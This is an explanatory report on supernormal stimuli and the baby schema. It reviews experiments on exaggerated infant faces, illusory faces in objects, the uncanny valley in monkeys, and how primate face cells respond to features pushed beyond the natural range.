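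Once an exaggerated feature appears in real animals, selection can act on how other animals respond to it. Ross-Smith suggests that gulls might gain little from striped bills, because a chick has to stop pecking at the bill to eat. Exaggerated features already exist in the common cuckoo, which lays its eggs in other birds' nests. According to work that Ross-Smith cites, the cuckoo chick's large, colourful gape and intense begging calls stimulate the foster parents more than the parents' own chicks do. The gape and the calls occur together, so this isn't clear evidence that the gape alone is supernormal, and Ross-Smith also cites a study with contrary evidence.

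Raising a cuckoo greatly reduces the foster parents' own reproduction, so selection should favour hosts that respond less to extreme begging. Selection may not have had enough time, or a weaker response might make hosts neglect their own hungriest chicks. In *Spectacular phenomena and limits to rationality in genetic and cultural evolution*, Enquist, Arak and colleagues (2002) argue that behaviour can be fully adaptive only at evolutionary equilibrium, and that game theory, which assumes such an equilibrium, often fails to account for how animals interact.

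### A discriminating detector and a template detector

A calculation shows how two detectors can both tell infants from adults but respond differently to exaggerated faces. Let *x* be a facial feature from Lorenz's baby schema, such as relative eye size. Suppose *x* averages 0 in adults and 1 in infants on an arbitrary scale, and follows a bell curve with a variance of 0.25 (a standard deviation of 0.5) in each group.

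A *discriminating detector* scores a face by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which here is how much more probable the value of *x* is for an infant than for an adult. With equal variances, the score is

[*x*² − (*x* − 1)²] / (2 × 0.25) = 4*x* − 2

An average adult scores −2 and an average infant scores 2. A face at *x* = 2, whose eyes are as far above the infant average as the infant average is above the adult one, scores 6. The bell curve would put about 2% of infants beyond this point, but real faces have physical limits. Even if no real infant had such eyes, this face would still score three times as high as an average infant.

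A *template detector* measures how closely a face matches the average infant's. One possible formula is exp(−2(*x* − 1)²), which equals 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as *x* moves away from 1 in either direction. Subtracting the same curve centred on the average adult gives a third detector, which behaves like an animal with peak shift.

| Value of *x* | Discriminating detector | Template detector | Peak-shift detector |
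|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (average adult) | −2 | 0.14 | −0.86 |
| 1 (average infant) | 2 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 1.1 | 2.4 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 2 (impossible face) | 6 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 10 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The columns use different scales, so only the rise and fall within each column matters. The discriminating detector responds most strongly to the most extreme face. The template detector gives the impossible face the same score as an average adult. The peak-shift detector responds most strongly to a face slightly more infantile than the average infant, and its response collapses for faces exaggerated beyond that.

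The discriminating detector calculates its score correctly. If a face at *x* = 2 must belong to either an infant or an adult, it almost certainly belongs to an infant. Errors arise when the score also controls something else, such as the urge to look at a face or care for it, as though it measured how good an example of an infant the face is.

The discriminating detector sorts real faces better than the template detector. If both accept a face once *x* passes 0.5, halfway between the averages, each mistakes about 16% of adults for infants and misses the 16% of infants below 0.5. But the template detector's response falls to the same level again at 1.5, so it also rejects the 16% of infants above that point. It therefore misses twice as many infants as the discriminating detector, while accepting almost as many adults. If natural selection acted only on this task, it would favour the discriminating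 detector, which is the one susceptible to exaggeration.

The unlimited rise depends on the assumption that both groups vary equally. If the variance among adults were 0.5 instead of 0.25, the discriminating detector's score would be about −*x*² + 4*x* − 1.65. This peaks at *x* = 2, and by *x* = 3 it has fallen to the score of an average infant. So even a detector built purely to discriminate can have a point beyond which further exaggeration lowers the score, and that point may lie outside the natural range.

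These differences suggest testing a real face detector with several eye sizes, including some well beyond the natural range. Comparing an average infant face with one whose eyes are slightly larger isn't enough, because both the discriminating detector and the peak-shift detector would respond more strongly to the larger eyes. The same applies to tests of ramp tuning in monkey face cells.

If the detector learns, the experimenter could also change the alternatives it has to distinguish from infants. If these had larger eyes than infants rather than smaller ones, a discriminating detector would come to respond most strongly to unnaturally small eyes, while a template detector would still respond most strongly to the average infant.

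## Exaggerated human faces and the baby schema

The large-eyed cartoon character may be a human equivalent of the gull chick's red rod. The usual explanation for its appeal is the baby schema, which Konrad Lorenz proposed in 1943. Lorenz and Tinbergen had introduced the idea of an innate releasing mechanism, which responds to a particular stimulus with a fixed pattern of behaviour. In the case of the baby schema, that behaviour is parental care.

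*Lorenz's classic 'baby schema'*, a 2024 critical review by Kawaguchi and Waller, translates Lorenz's original list of seven features: a large, thick head; a dominant, domed forehead; large eyes below the middle of the skull; short, thick limbs with large hands and feet; a rounded body; a soft, elastic surface; and chubby cheeks. The list does not include a small nose and mouth, although Lorenz's drawings show them and later researchers usually include them.

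Lorenz relied on visual impressions and made no systematic measurements. His well-known drawing pairs a child with a man, a jerboa with a hare, a Pekingese dog with a hound, and a robin with a golden oriole. Only the human pair differs in age, as each animal pair shows two adults, one of which people find cuter.

Lorenz thought that a young animal is cute in proportion to the number and effectiveness of these features, much as gull chicks seem to add up the features of the rod. He also wrote of an "optimal" ratio of head to body, which experiments might determine, so he apparently expected a still larger head to be less cute.

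### Altered photographs of infants

Many early tests of the idea used line drawings or schematic faces, which may reveal little about how adults respond to real infants. In 1979 Hildebrandt and Fitzgerald compared cuteness ratings of infant photographs with measurements of the faces. The infants rated cuter had larger eyes and foreheads, and shorter, narrower features. But the infants also differed in hairstyle, eye colour and symmetry, any of which might have affected the ratings.

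In *Baby Schema in Infant Faces Induces Cuteness Perception and Motivation for Caretaking* (2009), Glocker, Langleben and colleagues avoided this problem by altering photographs so that the same infant appeared with more or less of the schema. They measured the face width, forehead height, eye width, nose length, nose width and mouth width of 40 infants aged 7 to 13 months. They then made two versions of 17 of the photographs. The high-schema version had a wider face, a higher forehead, larger eyes, and a smaller nose and mouth. The low-schema version had the opposite changes.

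The researchers recruited 122 students and analysed the answers of 106. Each student saw all 51 pictures for four seconds each. One group rated how cute each infant was, and the other rated how much they would like to take care of it. Students rated the high-schema versions cutest, followed by the unaltered photographs and then the low-schema versions. Women's wish to care for the infants followed the same order. Men wanted to care for the low-schema infants least, but their ratings of the high-schema and unaltered infants did not differ significantly.

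This is good evidence that the altered features affect judgements of cuteness, because everything else about each infant stayed nearly the same. It is weaker evidence about care, because saying that one would like to look after an infant in a photograph takes no effort. Glocker and colleagues also told the students that each infant would appear in several versions, which may have encouraged them to look for differences. The result for men comes from only 19 people.

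### Did the altered faces leave the natural range?

Glocker and colleagues kept each feature within two standard deviations of the infant average so that the faces would look normal. The average infant's eye was 18.5% as wide as its face, with a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points. The widest eye allowed was therefore about 20.3% of the face's width, which is only about a tenth wider than average, while a cartoon character's eyes can be far wider.

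Each feature of a high-schema face was therefore within the natural range, but the combination was much more unusual. Real infants tend to mix high-schema and low-schema features, such as large eyes with a wide nose. Glocker and colleagues gave each face an overall score by averaging its six features, each measured in standard deviations. The unaltered faces averaged 0, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the high-schema faces averaged 1.0. A typical high-schema face thus scored more than three of these standard deviations above the average infant. If such scores follow a bell curve, only about one infant in 2,000 would reach 1.0, but this figure is very rough because the spread was estimated from 17 faces.

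The students' preference for these rare combinations is evidence against a template detector centred on the average infant, but it is consistent with both a discriminating detector and one with peak shift. The study also compared averages, so it doesn't show that any altered face was cuter than the cutest real infant, as a supernormal stimulus would have to be.

### Larger exaggerations

An experiment from 1999 used larger changes in eye size. Thirty-two students compared pairs of drawings of women's faces that differed only in the eyes. One face in each pair had eyes three standard deviations larger than the adult average, and the other had eyes three standard deviations smaller. All but one student found the faces with larger eyes more attractive. If eye width follows a bell curve, fewer than one adult in 700 has eyes that wide.

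But the students never compared the large eyes with ordinary ones. If attractiveness rises to a peak as eyes grow and then falls equally steeply, preferring the larger eyes would show only that the peak is above the average size. The peak could still be well within the natural range. In a preliminary test, people who saw the large-eyed drawings one at a time gave them an average of only 3 out of 5 for attractiveness.

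Some direct evidence of a peak exists for another feature, the height of the eyes, nose and mouth on the head. An infant's high forehead places them low, so lowering them exaggerates the baby schema. *Effects of the height of the internal features of faces* (Geldart, Maurer and Henderson, 1999) describes a 1977 study by Sternglanz and colleagues in which adults rated drawings of infants' faces. The adults found the faces most attractive when the features were at a medium height and least attractive when they were high, so lowering the features made the faces more attractive only up to a point. Cuteness may not follow the same curve as attractiveness, though.

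Miesler, Leder and Herrmann (2011), in *Isn't It Cute*, found another possible limit while editing photographs of young adults to make their features more babyish. Changing the size of the features by 20% made the faces look unnatural, so they used 10% instead. Kawaguchi and Waller cite measurements in which an adult's eye was on average 17% as wide as the face, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. An eye 20% wider would be roughly three standard deviations above average. The faces therefore began to look unnatural at about the edge of the natural range of eye size. This doesn't show that they were less cute, and the nose and mouth had changed too.

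These experiments suggest that exaggeration has limits in human faces, but none of them varied a single feature from ordinary to impossible values, so they don't show where cuteness peaks or how steeply it falls afterwards.

### Near-realistic monkey faces

An exaggerated photograph might also put people off because it looks almost real. In 1970 the roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested that artificial faces become more appealing as they become more humanlike, until they look nearly human and suddenly seem eerie. This dip in appeal is called the *uncanny valley*.

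In *Monkey visual behavior falls into the uncanny valley*, Steckenfinger and Ghazanfar (2009) showed five long-tailed macaques real monkey faces, unrealistic synthetic faces and realistic synthetic faces. The monkeys looked least at the realistic synthetic faces. If monkeys share the human reaction to almost realistic faces, it probably doesn't depend on ideas about what separates people from machines. But Discover's *Creepy Cyber-Monkeys Dwell in the Primate "Uncanny Valley"* points out that the monkeys may have found the other faces more interesting, rather than disliked these. Signs of unease, such as sweating or dilated pupils, would help to show which explanation is right.

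The pictures make the result harder to interpret. Carp, Santistevan and colleagues (2022), in *Monkey visual attention does not fall into the uncanny valley*, note that the unrealistic face was grey with red pupils, while the realistic one was in colour. The grey face may have held the monkeys' gaze because it was strange. Carp and colleagues therefore made faces at five levels of realism, all with hair and natural colouring, and showed them to 11 rhesus monkeys. Neither the number nor the length of the monkeys' looks showed an overall dip. Two of many finer comparisons resembled a valley. In one, the monkeys looked less often at the eyes of the most realistic synthetic face than at those of the real face or a slightly less realistic synthetic one, but only when the expression was neutral.

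Other experiments also disagree. *A Naturalistic Dynamic Monkey Head Avatar Elicits Species-Typical Reactions* reports an uncanny reaction to a degraded animated monkey head but not to a highly naturalistic one. Carp and colleagues describe another experiment in which long-tailed and rhesus macaques looked equally long at real, realistic and unrealistic faces. The uncanny valley in monkeys therefore seems to depend heavily on how experimenters make the pictures.

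These experiments varied realism rather than the size of any feature, so they don't show that monkeys avoid exaggerated faces. But they suggest a problem with using photographs to test exaggeration. If people responded less to photographs with very large eyes, the eyes might be too large to trigger the response, or the whole picture might look wrong. Testing the same eye sizes in drawings would help separate these explanations, because people don't expect drawings to look real.

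### Are infant faces rewarding?

Cuteness ratings show how people judge a face, not whether they will work to see more of it.

In *Reported maternal tendencies predict the reward value of infant facial cuteness*, Hahn, DeBruine and Jones showed 200 women without children cuter and less cute versions of ten infant faces. They made these versions using the differences in shape between the 20 infants that earlier raters had found cutest and the 20 they had found least cute. Half the women rated the pictures. The other half controlled how long each picture stayed on the screen. The default was four seconds, and each key press added or removed a tenth of a second.

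On average, the number of presses to keep a face minus the number to remove it was 5.9 higher for the cuter versions, which gave the women about 0.6 seconds more with each one. The ratings differed by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale.

The key presses are better evidence of reward than the ratings or the looking times in earlier sections, because the women had to act to change what they saw. But pressing a key takes little effort, and a woman might keep a face on screen out of curiosity. The experiment also had no unaltered faces, so it doesn't show that people will work harder to see an exaggerated infant face than an ordinary one.

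How highly people rate a face can also differ from how rewarding they find it. Hahn and colleagues cite an experiment in which heterosexual men rated attractive faces of both sexes above unattractive ones, but their key presses differed between attractive and unattractive faces only when the faces were female. A high cuteness rating therefore doesn't establish that someone wants to keep looking at a face.

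In *Baby schema modulates the brain reward system in nulliparous women*, Glocker, Langleben and colleagues (2009) looked for a reward response in the brain. Sixteen women without children viewed the 51 infant pictures in a scanner and rated their cuteness. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in anticipating reward, increased with the baby schema. It was higher for the high-schema versions than for the unaltered or low-schema ones, which did not differ significantly from each other.

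Many earlier brain-scan studies compared responses to infants and adults, so they couldn't separate a response to the schema from a response to infants in general. This study used only pictures of infants. But activity in this region is only indirect evidence of reward, since it also accompanies other processes, such as cooperation and social bonding. The women were judging cuteness during the scans, which may have contributed to the activity. Kawaguchi and Waller also cite two studies by another group that found no difference in brain responses between levels of the schema. Those studies tested mothers, which might explain the different results, although nobody has shown that being a parent changes the response to the schema.

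The clearest evidence that an infant's appearance alone can be rewarding comes from common marmosets, which are small monkeys. Kawaguchi and Waller describe an experiment in which marmosets learned to press a lever to see a replica cast from two-day-old infants, even though it offered no social contact. In a similar test, pictures of infants were also rewarding for young rhesus monkeys, but not for chimpanzees. These results make it plausible that a lifeless copy of an infant can trigger a reward signal in some primates, but they don't show that the signal is inborn or that a face alone would be enough to trigger it.

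### Babyish cars and illusory faces

People also find baby-schema features cute in things that are clearly not infants. Miesler and colleagues altered photographs of 16 car fronts, making the headlights 20% larger, the middle grille 20% smaller, and the lower air intake, which corresponds to the mouth, narrower and taller. For comparison, they made similar but smaller changes to the faces of 16 young adults.

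Fifty-seven students took part, and the main analysis included 28 who saw cars and 21 who saw faces. Electrodes recorded activity in the muscle that raises the corners of the mouth, which can be slightly active without a visible smile. When the students rated cuteness, this muscle was more active for the babyish cars than for the originals, and the difference appeared within a second. It was also more active for the babyish faces than for the original ones.

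The effect was small. Compared with the second before each picture, activity rose slightly for the babyish cars and fell slightly for the originals. It barely changed for the babyish faces, so their difference from the original faces arose mainly because activity fell for the originals.

Miesler and colleagues showed each picture twice while the students rated cuteness, to see whether the response would fade. The response to the babyish pictures hardly changed, which the researchers took as a sign that people don't quickly get used to the baby schema. But the response to the original pictures rose, and by the second showing the babyish versions no longer drew a significantly stronger response.

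The students had also seen every picture twice before, while rating attractiveness. The babyish features had no effect on the muscle then, even though the pictures were new. The response therefore seems to depend on thinking about cuteness, so it is poor evidence of an automatic reaction. The experiment compared the cars only with other cars, so it doesn't show that a car can trigger a stronger response than a real infant.

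*Social Perception of Illusory Faces* (He, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that altered the shapes of faces seen in everyday objects. In one experiment, 41 people rated the cuteness of 25 illusory faces, each shown with a round chin and with a pointed chin. The round-chinned versions scored about a quarter of a point higher on a ten-point scale. The difference was statistically reliable and matches the effect of roundness in real faces.

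Moving the mouths of 15 illusory faces closer to or further from the eyes did not affect the faces' cuteness, although a shorter distance makes real infants cuter. The change was only ten pixels, and participants complained that pictures seemed to repeat, so the experiment may not have been sensitive enough to detect an effect.

He and colleagues also varied how wide the faces were relative to their height. This is a rare case in which every average was outside the natural range. The ratio is about 1.3 to 2.4 in real faces, but it averaged 2.7 in the narrower versions of the illusory faces and 3.7 in the wider ones. The two versions were almost equally cute, whereas a detector whose response kept rising with face width should have favoured the wider one. But the researchers made the narrower versions by cropping the sides of the photographs, so this is only weak evidence that the effect of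 width levels off.

### Differences between people

Women's interest in caring for children seems to affect how rewarding they find cute infants, but not how cute they think the infants look. Hahn and colleagues asked the women how much they enjoyed being with children, how maternal they felt and how much they wanted children of their own. Women with stronger maternal tendencies pressed more keys for the cuter faces relative to the less cute ones (a correlation of 0.35). Among the women who rated the faces, maternal tendencies were not significantly related to how much cuter they rated the cuter versions.

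Spencer and colleagues found a similar split in 81 women without children, as Dolan (2024) reports in *Oxytocin sensitivity influences women's responses to infant cuteness*. More nurturing women had stronger brain responses to high-schema infants. Women with less methylation (a chemical change) of the oxytocin receptor gene, who may be more sensitive to the hormone, had stronger responses in the smiling muscle. Neither difference affected how much the schema changed the women's ratings. Cuteness ratings may therefore miss much of the variation in how strongly people respond to a face. Spencer cautions that very little evidence yet links these responses to actual care.

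Bos, Spencer and Montoya (2018), in *Oxytocin reduces neural activation in response to infant faces*, gave oxytocin as a nasal spray to 23 women without children. It weakened their brain responses to infant faces in several regions, including two involved in reward, although the researchers had expected it to strengthen them. More oxytocin therefore doesn't simply make infants more rewarding.

Evidence about other hormones is inconsistent too. Saxton, Pollet and colleagues (2020), in *Children aged 7–9 prefer cuteness in baby faces*, describe an earlier finding that women detect infant cuteness better before menopause than after it. In their own study, women just above the average age of menopause did no worse than women just below it, but the comparison involved only 55 women and used age as a stand-in for menopause. One study found that women who used hormonal contraceptives were more sensitive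 to cuteness, but later work has cast doubt on this.

### Is the baby schema an innate trigger?

Lorenz's proposal concerns adults who might care for a child, so measuring how long infants look at faces can't test it directly, but it can show whether people are drawn to infantile features from early in life. The 1999 study of eye size tested 40 five-month-olds as well as adults. The infants looked equally long at the drawings with larger and smaller eyes. Another 40 infants saw colour photographs of women whose eyes were two standard deviations larger or smaller than average. These infants looked slightly but significantly longer at the faces with larger eyes.

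Large eyes may attract infants because eyes are important to them in any face, and probably not because large eyes look babyish. *An adult face bias in infants* (2017) reports that infants of three and a half and six months looked longer at adult faces than at infant faces. The infants were white and showed this preference only with white faces, which suggests that they had learned it from the adults around them. In other experiments, five-month-olds tended to look longer at faces with high features, and so small foreheads, than at faces with the low features of the baby schema.

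Older children respond to infantile features more like adults. Kawaguchi and Waller cite work in which such features affected the cuteness ratings and gaze of children aged three to six. Saxton and colleagues asked 65 children aged seven to nine to choose the cuter of two versions of the same infant's picture. The children tended to choose the version that adults would call cuter, but they did so reliably with only one of two sets of pictures, and less often than adults did. Children of that age have seen many dolls and cartoons, so their response could be inborn, learned or both. Glocker and colleagues likewise say that their brain scans cannot separate the effects of evolution from those of culture.

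Kawaguchi and Waller also argue that researchers use "baby schema" for two different things. Some mean any infant face as opposed to an adult one, and others mean how much a face of any age has certain features. Evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for the other. People may respond strongly to infants because they recognise them as infants, without being especially sensitive to the size of their eyes. Several studies have found that eye size by itself is only weakly related to cuteness, and one that used ratings to identify the important features found that cuter infants had wider foreheads, smaller chins, bigger smiles and rounder features.

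Studies of animal faces also complicate the idea that people are responding to signs of infancy. In the measurements that Kawaguchi and Waller cite, kittens' eyes were slightly narrower relative to their faces than adult cats' eyes, and puppies' eyes were no different from adult dogs'. Yet children looked longer at kittens and puppies that had been given larger eyes and other features of the human baby schema, even though wider eyes are less typical of kittens. People may be applying a standard for human infants to other species, or large eyes may be appealing for a reason unrelated to infancy. But in photographs of Barbary macaques, faces with higher baby-schema scores did not look cuter or younger to people.

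If the schema evolved to secure care for infants, similar features might have the same effect in other species whose young need care. Kawaguchi and Waller know of no study that has tested whether the facial proportions that people find cute influence how animals treat their own young. In chimpanzees, face colour mattered more than face shape for telling infants from adults, so other primates may rely on different signs of infancy.

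## Recordings from the brain: what the cells respond to

Looking times, key presses and ratings show how people and animals react to a picture, but many brain processes contribute to each reaction. Recordings of brain activity measure the face detector more directly. They can show whether an illusory face activates it because the parts are arranged like a face, or because some of the parts, such as two dark holes, would activate it in any arrangement. They can also show whether a cell's response keeps rising when a feature is exaggerated beyond its natural range.

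### How quickly the brain responds to an illusory face

The search tests suggested that adults detect illusory faces rapidly, rather than slowly reinterpreting an ordinary object. In *Rapid and dynamic processing of face pareidolia in the human brain*, Wardle, Taubert and colleagues (2020) tested this more directly by timing the brain's response to 32 illusory faces, 32 matched objects and 32 human faces. They used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects the weak magnetic fields from brain activity, while 22 people looked at each photograph for a fifth of a second. The participants only had to judge whether each picture tilted left or right, so nothing prompted them to search for faces.

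For each moment after a picture appeared, the researchers trained a computer program to distinguish the brain's responses to illusory faces from its responses to matched objects. They tested the program on pictures it had not been trained on, so it could succeed only by using something illusory faces have in common. It was most accurate about 160 milliseconds after the picture appeared. A program that separated human faces from objects also had a peak in accuracy at that time. Slow reinterpretation should have produced a later peak for the illusory faces, so the result favours a fast detector.

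Human faces produced a second peak at about 260 milliseconds, but illusory faces did not. Wardle and colleagues conclude that the brain's response to illusory faces at first resembles its response to real faces more than its response to matched objects does, but that within about 250 milliseconds the brain responds to illusory faces as it does to ordinary objects.

Even so, an illusory face may still never be closer to a face than to an object. Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, reanalysed the recordings as part of a study of artificial networks. At five-millisecond steps, they compared the dissimilarity between the brain's responses to each pair of pictures with two ideal patterns. One pattern grouped illusory faces with human faces and apart from objects, and the other grouped them with objects and apart from human faces. Gupta and Dobs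 then calculated how well each pattern fitted the recordings after allowing for the other.

The brain's response to illusory faces was most similar to its response to real faces 165 milliseconds after the picture appeared, with a correlation of 0.08. Its similarity to the response to objects peaked at 255 milliseconds, with a correlation of 0.20. From 130 milliseconds onwards, the response was closer to that for objects than to that for faces, even when the similarity to faces was at its peak. Gupta and Dobs could still detect a weak similarity to faces after more than 800 milliseconds.

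To find where in the brain this happens, Wardle and colleagues showed the same pictures to people in an fMRI scanner and analysed data from 16 of the people. Activity in two face-selective regions, the fusiform face area and the occipital face area, distinguished illusory faces from matched objects. Activity in an object-selective region and a scene-selective region did not. The researchers conclude that only the face regions register the illusion, and a search across the whole brain found much the same places. But the published statistics imply that the program used to tell the two kinds of picture apart from brain activity was right only about 52% of the time in the face regions, compared with 51% in the object region and 50% for guessing.

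### Electrodes inside the human brain

MEG sensors sit outside the head, and fMRI measures blood supply rather than the activity of neurons. *The neural basis of face pareidolia with human intracerebral recordings* (Cerrahoğlu, Jacques and colleagues, 2025) avoided both limitations by using electrodes that doctors had implanted in the brains of 44 people with epilepsy to find the source of their seizures. The electrodes had 2,695 recording contacts along the underside of the occipital and temporal lobes, including in regions towards the front that fMRI measures poorly.

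The patients saw six pictures a second. Most were ordinary objects, but every sixth picture was a human face or, in separate sequences, an object with an illusory face. The researchers used frequency tagging, as Buiatti and colleagues had with newborns. A patient's brain activity could show a once-a-second rhythm only if the brain responded differently to every sixth picture than to the rest.

Of the 182 contacts that distinguished illusory faces from other objects, 162 (89%) also distinguished human faces. The other 20 were scattered and responded weakly. At the shared contacts, the response to illusory faces was on average 27% as large as the response to human faces. Contacts that responded more strongly to human faces tended to respond more strongly to illusory ones, with a correlation of 0.66. Noise in the recordings would have limited even a perfect match to about 0.75. In the part of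 the fusiform gyrus with the largest responses, activity began 126 milliseconds after a human face appeared and 136 milliseconds after an illusory one, a difference well within the uncertainty of the estimates.

This is good evidence that illusory faces engage the same circuits as real faces, about as early but much more weakly. Of the 753 contacts that distinguished human faces, only 162 also distinguished illusory faces. The early response also makes it unlikely that higher regions first detect the object's resemblance to a face and then send this interpretation back.

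The fusiform gyrus responded to illusory faces until about 600 milliseconds, while Wardle and colleagues found that the brain's response to them comes to resemble its response to objects within 250 milliseconds. Both findings can be true because the two studies measured different things. A face region can go on distinguishing a face-like pepper from other objects while activity across the whole brain resembles the response to any pepper. The weak but lasting similarity that Gupta and Dobs found fits this explanation.

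The patients watched for colour changes in a small cross, and nobody recorded whether they saw a face in each object. The 27% figure is therefore ambiguous. Each illusory face might produce about a quarter of the normal response, or the network might respond fully about one time in four, when the patient notices the face. Cerrahoğlu and colleagues suggest asking people what they saw on each trial, which would show which is right.

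### Parts or layout?

None of these human studies rearranged the parts of an object, so they can't show what the face network was responding to. In *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* (2024), Sharma, Vinken and colleagues tested this in eight macaques. They recorded from the inferotemporal cortex, the part of the temporal lobe that responds to complex shapes, at 208 sites in its central area and 163 in its anterior area, which lies further forward. Each site picked up the firing of several neighbouring cells. The monkeys kept their eyes on a dot while pictures, including 100 illusory faces and 100 matched objects, appeared for a tenth of a second each.

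The researchers measured each site's preference for one set of pictures over another as the difference between its average responses to the two sets, in standard deviations. They counted a site as face-selective if it preferred real faces to objects by more than one standard deviation. These sites also preferred illusory faces to matched objects, by 0.30 standard deviations in the central area and 0.53 in the anterior area. Sites with a stronger preference for real faces also tended to have a stronger preference for illusory ones.

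Overall, though, face cells responded less to illusory faces than to real ones. A supernormal response in these cells therefore probably doesn't explain why rhesus monkeys in the 2017 looking test looked longer at illusory faces than at the faces of other monkeys.

Sharma and colleagues then compared the responses to 200 illusory faces with people's ratings of how easily they could see a face in each image. The ratings explained almost none of the variation in a face-selective site's response across these images, about 0% in the central area and 2% in the anterior area. Combining all the sites in an area raised this only to 2.5% and 6.7%, although the measurements were reliable enough for up to 61% and 78% to be explained.

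The researchers also compared the ten illusory faces rated least face-like with the ten matched objects rated most face-like. Both groups averaged about 3 out of 10. The face-selective sites still responded more strongly to the illusory faces, so something other than the apparent face must have driven their response.

To test the layout directly, Sharma and colleagues cut each picture into quarters and shuffled them, which kept the holes, knobs and slots but destroyed their arrangement. They also showed the quarters one at a time and added up the responses to the quarters containing the "eyes". One hundred people rated how easily they could see a face in the same kinds of picture. The table shows how much of the preference for illusory faces over matched objects remained after each change, as a percentage of the preference with whole pictures.

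| Picture shown | Monkey cells, central area | Monkey cells, anterior area | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quarters shuffled | 37% | 57% | 15.4% |
| Only the quarters with "eyes" | 75% | 78% | 15.5% |

People's ratings depended almost entirely on the layout. The average fell from 7.2 for whole illusory faces to 1.8 for shuffled ones, and what remained came mostly from people who had mentally reassembled the quarters. Those who said they never did this rated the shuffled illusory faces no higher than ordinary matched objects.

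The monkeys' cells kept about three-quarters of their preference when only the "eyes" were shown, even though an egg yolk alone in a corner of the screen just looks like an egg yolk. The quarters without "eyes" contributed much less, especially in the anterior area. Moving the "eye" quarters to new positions made little difference. Shuffling did weaken the preference, but it had the same effect at sites that were not face-selective, so some of the loss must come from breaking up the object rather than from removing a face-like layout.

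The cells may simply respond to properties that eyes share with many other things, such as roundness or strong contrast. To test this, the researchers described each picture with an image-recognition network and used responses to ordinary objects, without any pictures of faces, to estimate which visual features each site preferred. These estimates predicted how strongly each site would prefer illusory faces, with correlations of 0.71 and 0.76 between prediction and observation. A general preference for certain shapes and contrasts thus accounts for much of the apparent response to illusory faces.

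The choice of pictures may have exaggerated the importance of the "eyes". The researchers took the 50 illusory faces that had produced the strongest responses and kept the 34 in which "eyes" and "mouth" fell into different quarters. Objects with especially eye-like parts could be over-represented in this set. Because they compared monkey cells with human ratings, Sharma and colleagues also leave open whether they found a gap between cells and perception or a difference between species. Monkeys may see the shuffled parts as no less face-like than the whole. Showing the shuffled pictures to patients with electrodes in the face network would help settle this.

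### Ramp tuning in the monkey face patches

Freiwald and colleagues used cartoon faces to see how a cell's response changes as one feature grows. They recorded from the middle face patch of three macaques, where 94% of 286 cells were face-selective. Although the cartoons lacked skin, texture and depth, they drew 83% as strong a response as real faces on average, compared with 17% for objects. Some cells responded at least as strongly to a cartoon as to a photograph of a face, and for 45% of the cells tested with both, a cartoon was the best or second-best stimulus.

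Each cartoon had 19 adjustable features, such as face width, the distance between the eyes and iris size. Each feature had 11 possible values. The researchers changed all 19 at random every 117 milliseconds, then worked out how each one had affected a cell's firing. Of 272 cells, 90% were sensitive to at least one feature, but the average was fewer than three features per cell. The proportions of the face affected 59% of the cells and iris size 46%, whereas the nose and mouth hardly mattered.

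Where a feature affected a cell, the researchers plotted a tuning curve, which shows the cell's response at each value of the feature. Of these curves, 62% peaked at an extreme value of the feature. Peaks at the most extreme values were six times as common as peaks one step closer to the middle, although the pictures at these two steps looked much alike. Most curves that peaked at one extreme were lowest at the other, with the response rising almost in a straight line between them.

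Some of those extremes lay well outside the natural range. The eyes could nearly merge or sit against the edges of the face, and the narrowest and widest faces had proportions that no living primate has. For these features, many cells responded most strongly to an impossible face. This is the clearest evidence in the report so far that individual face cells can respond more strongly to an unnatural value of a feature than to any natural one.

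For most features, increasing the value strengthened some cells' responses and weakened others'. Some cells, for example, fired most when the eyes were far apart and others when they were close together. But about seven in ten of the cells sensitive to iris size, or a third of all the cells, responded most to the largest irises. Larger irises should therefore raise the patch's total response, which fits the idea that big eyes are especially effective. However, Freiwald and colleagues' examples of impossible values are eye spacing and face shape, not iris size, so the largest irises may not have been far beyond natural ones.

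Most cells responded strongly at one end of the range and weakly at the other. The researchers therefore also rule out the possibility that extreme features simply caught the monkeys' attention. Very narrow and very wide faces are equally odd, so attention should have produced strong responses at both ends.

Layout mattered more in the cartoon experiments than in those with shuffled pictures. When the researchers showed each feature without the rest of the face, 14 of 49 cells lost their sensitivity to the feature they had been tuned to. The others still responded to the feature alone, but its effect was on average 2.2 times as large in a whole face. Turning the cartoons upside down eliminated the cells' sensitivity to eyebrows, but many cells became sensitive to the mouth, which was now where the eyes and eyebrows normally are. The cells apparently responded to each part as if it were the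 feature normally found in that position in an upright face.

### The axis code

Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, extended the finding of ramp tuning to realistic faces. They described each face by 50 numbers, 25 for its shape and 25 for its appearance, such as skin tone and texture. They recorded from 205 cells in two monkeys while showing the animals 2,000 computer-generated faces. Each cell's response depended on the face's position along a single direction in this 50-dimensional space, which they call the cell's axis.

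*Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* gives the rule as

*r* = **c** · **f** + *c*₀

Here *r* is the cell's response, **f** is the list of numbers that describes the face, **c** is the list of weights the cell gives those numbers, and *c*₀ is a constant. The dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results. Suppose a cell has a weight of 3 for eye size and 1 for the roundness of the face, a constant of 10 spikes per second, and no other weights. If both features are measured in standard deviations from the average face, an average face produces 10 spikes per second. A face with eyes two standard deviations larger than average produces 10 + (3 × 2) = 16. A face with eyes one standard deviation larger and roundness three standard deviations greater also produces 10 + (3 × 1) + (1 × 3) = 16.

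The cell's response alone can't distinguish these two faces. Chang and Tsao confirmed this prediction by constructing faces that looked very different but drew identical responses from a cell. To identify a face, the brain has to combine the responses of many cells with different axes. When Chang and Tsao did this with their recordings, they could pick the correct face out of 40 about 75% of the time.

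Like the discriminating detector described earlier, the formula has no peak. It predicts 28 spikes per second for eyes six standard deviations larger than average, and more for still larger eyes. A real cell can't fire without limit, so the formula must fail for large enough eyes. Chang and Tsao's faces were about as far from the average as real faces are, so their experiment establishes the ramp mainly within the natural range. The impossible cartoons show that some ramps continue beyond it.

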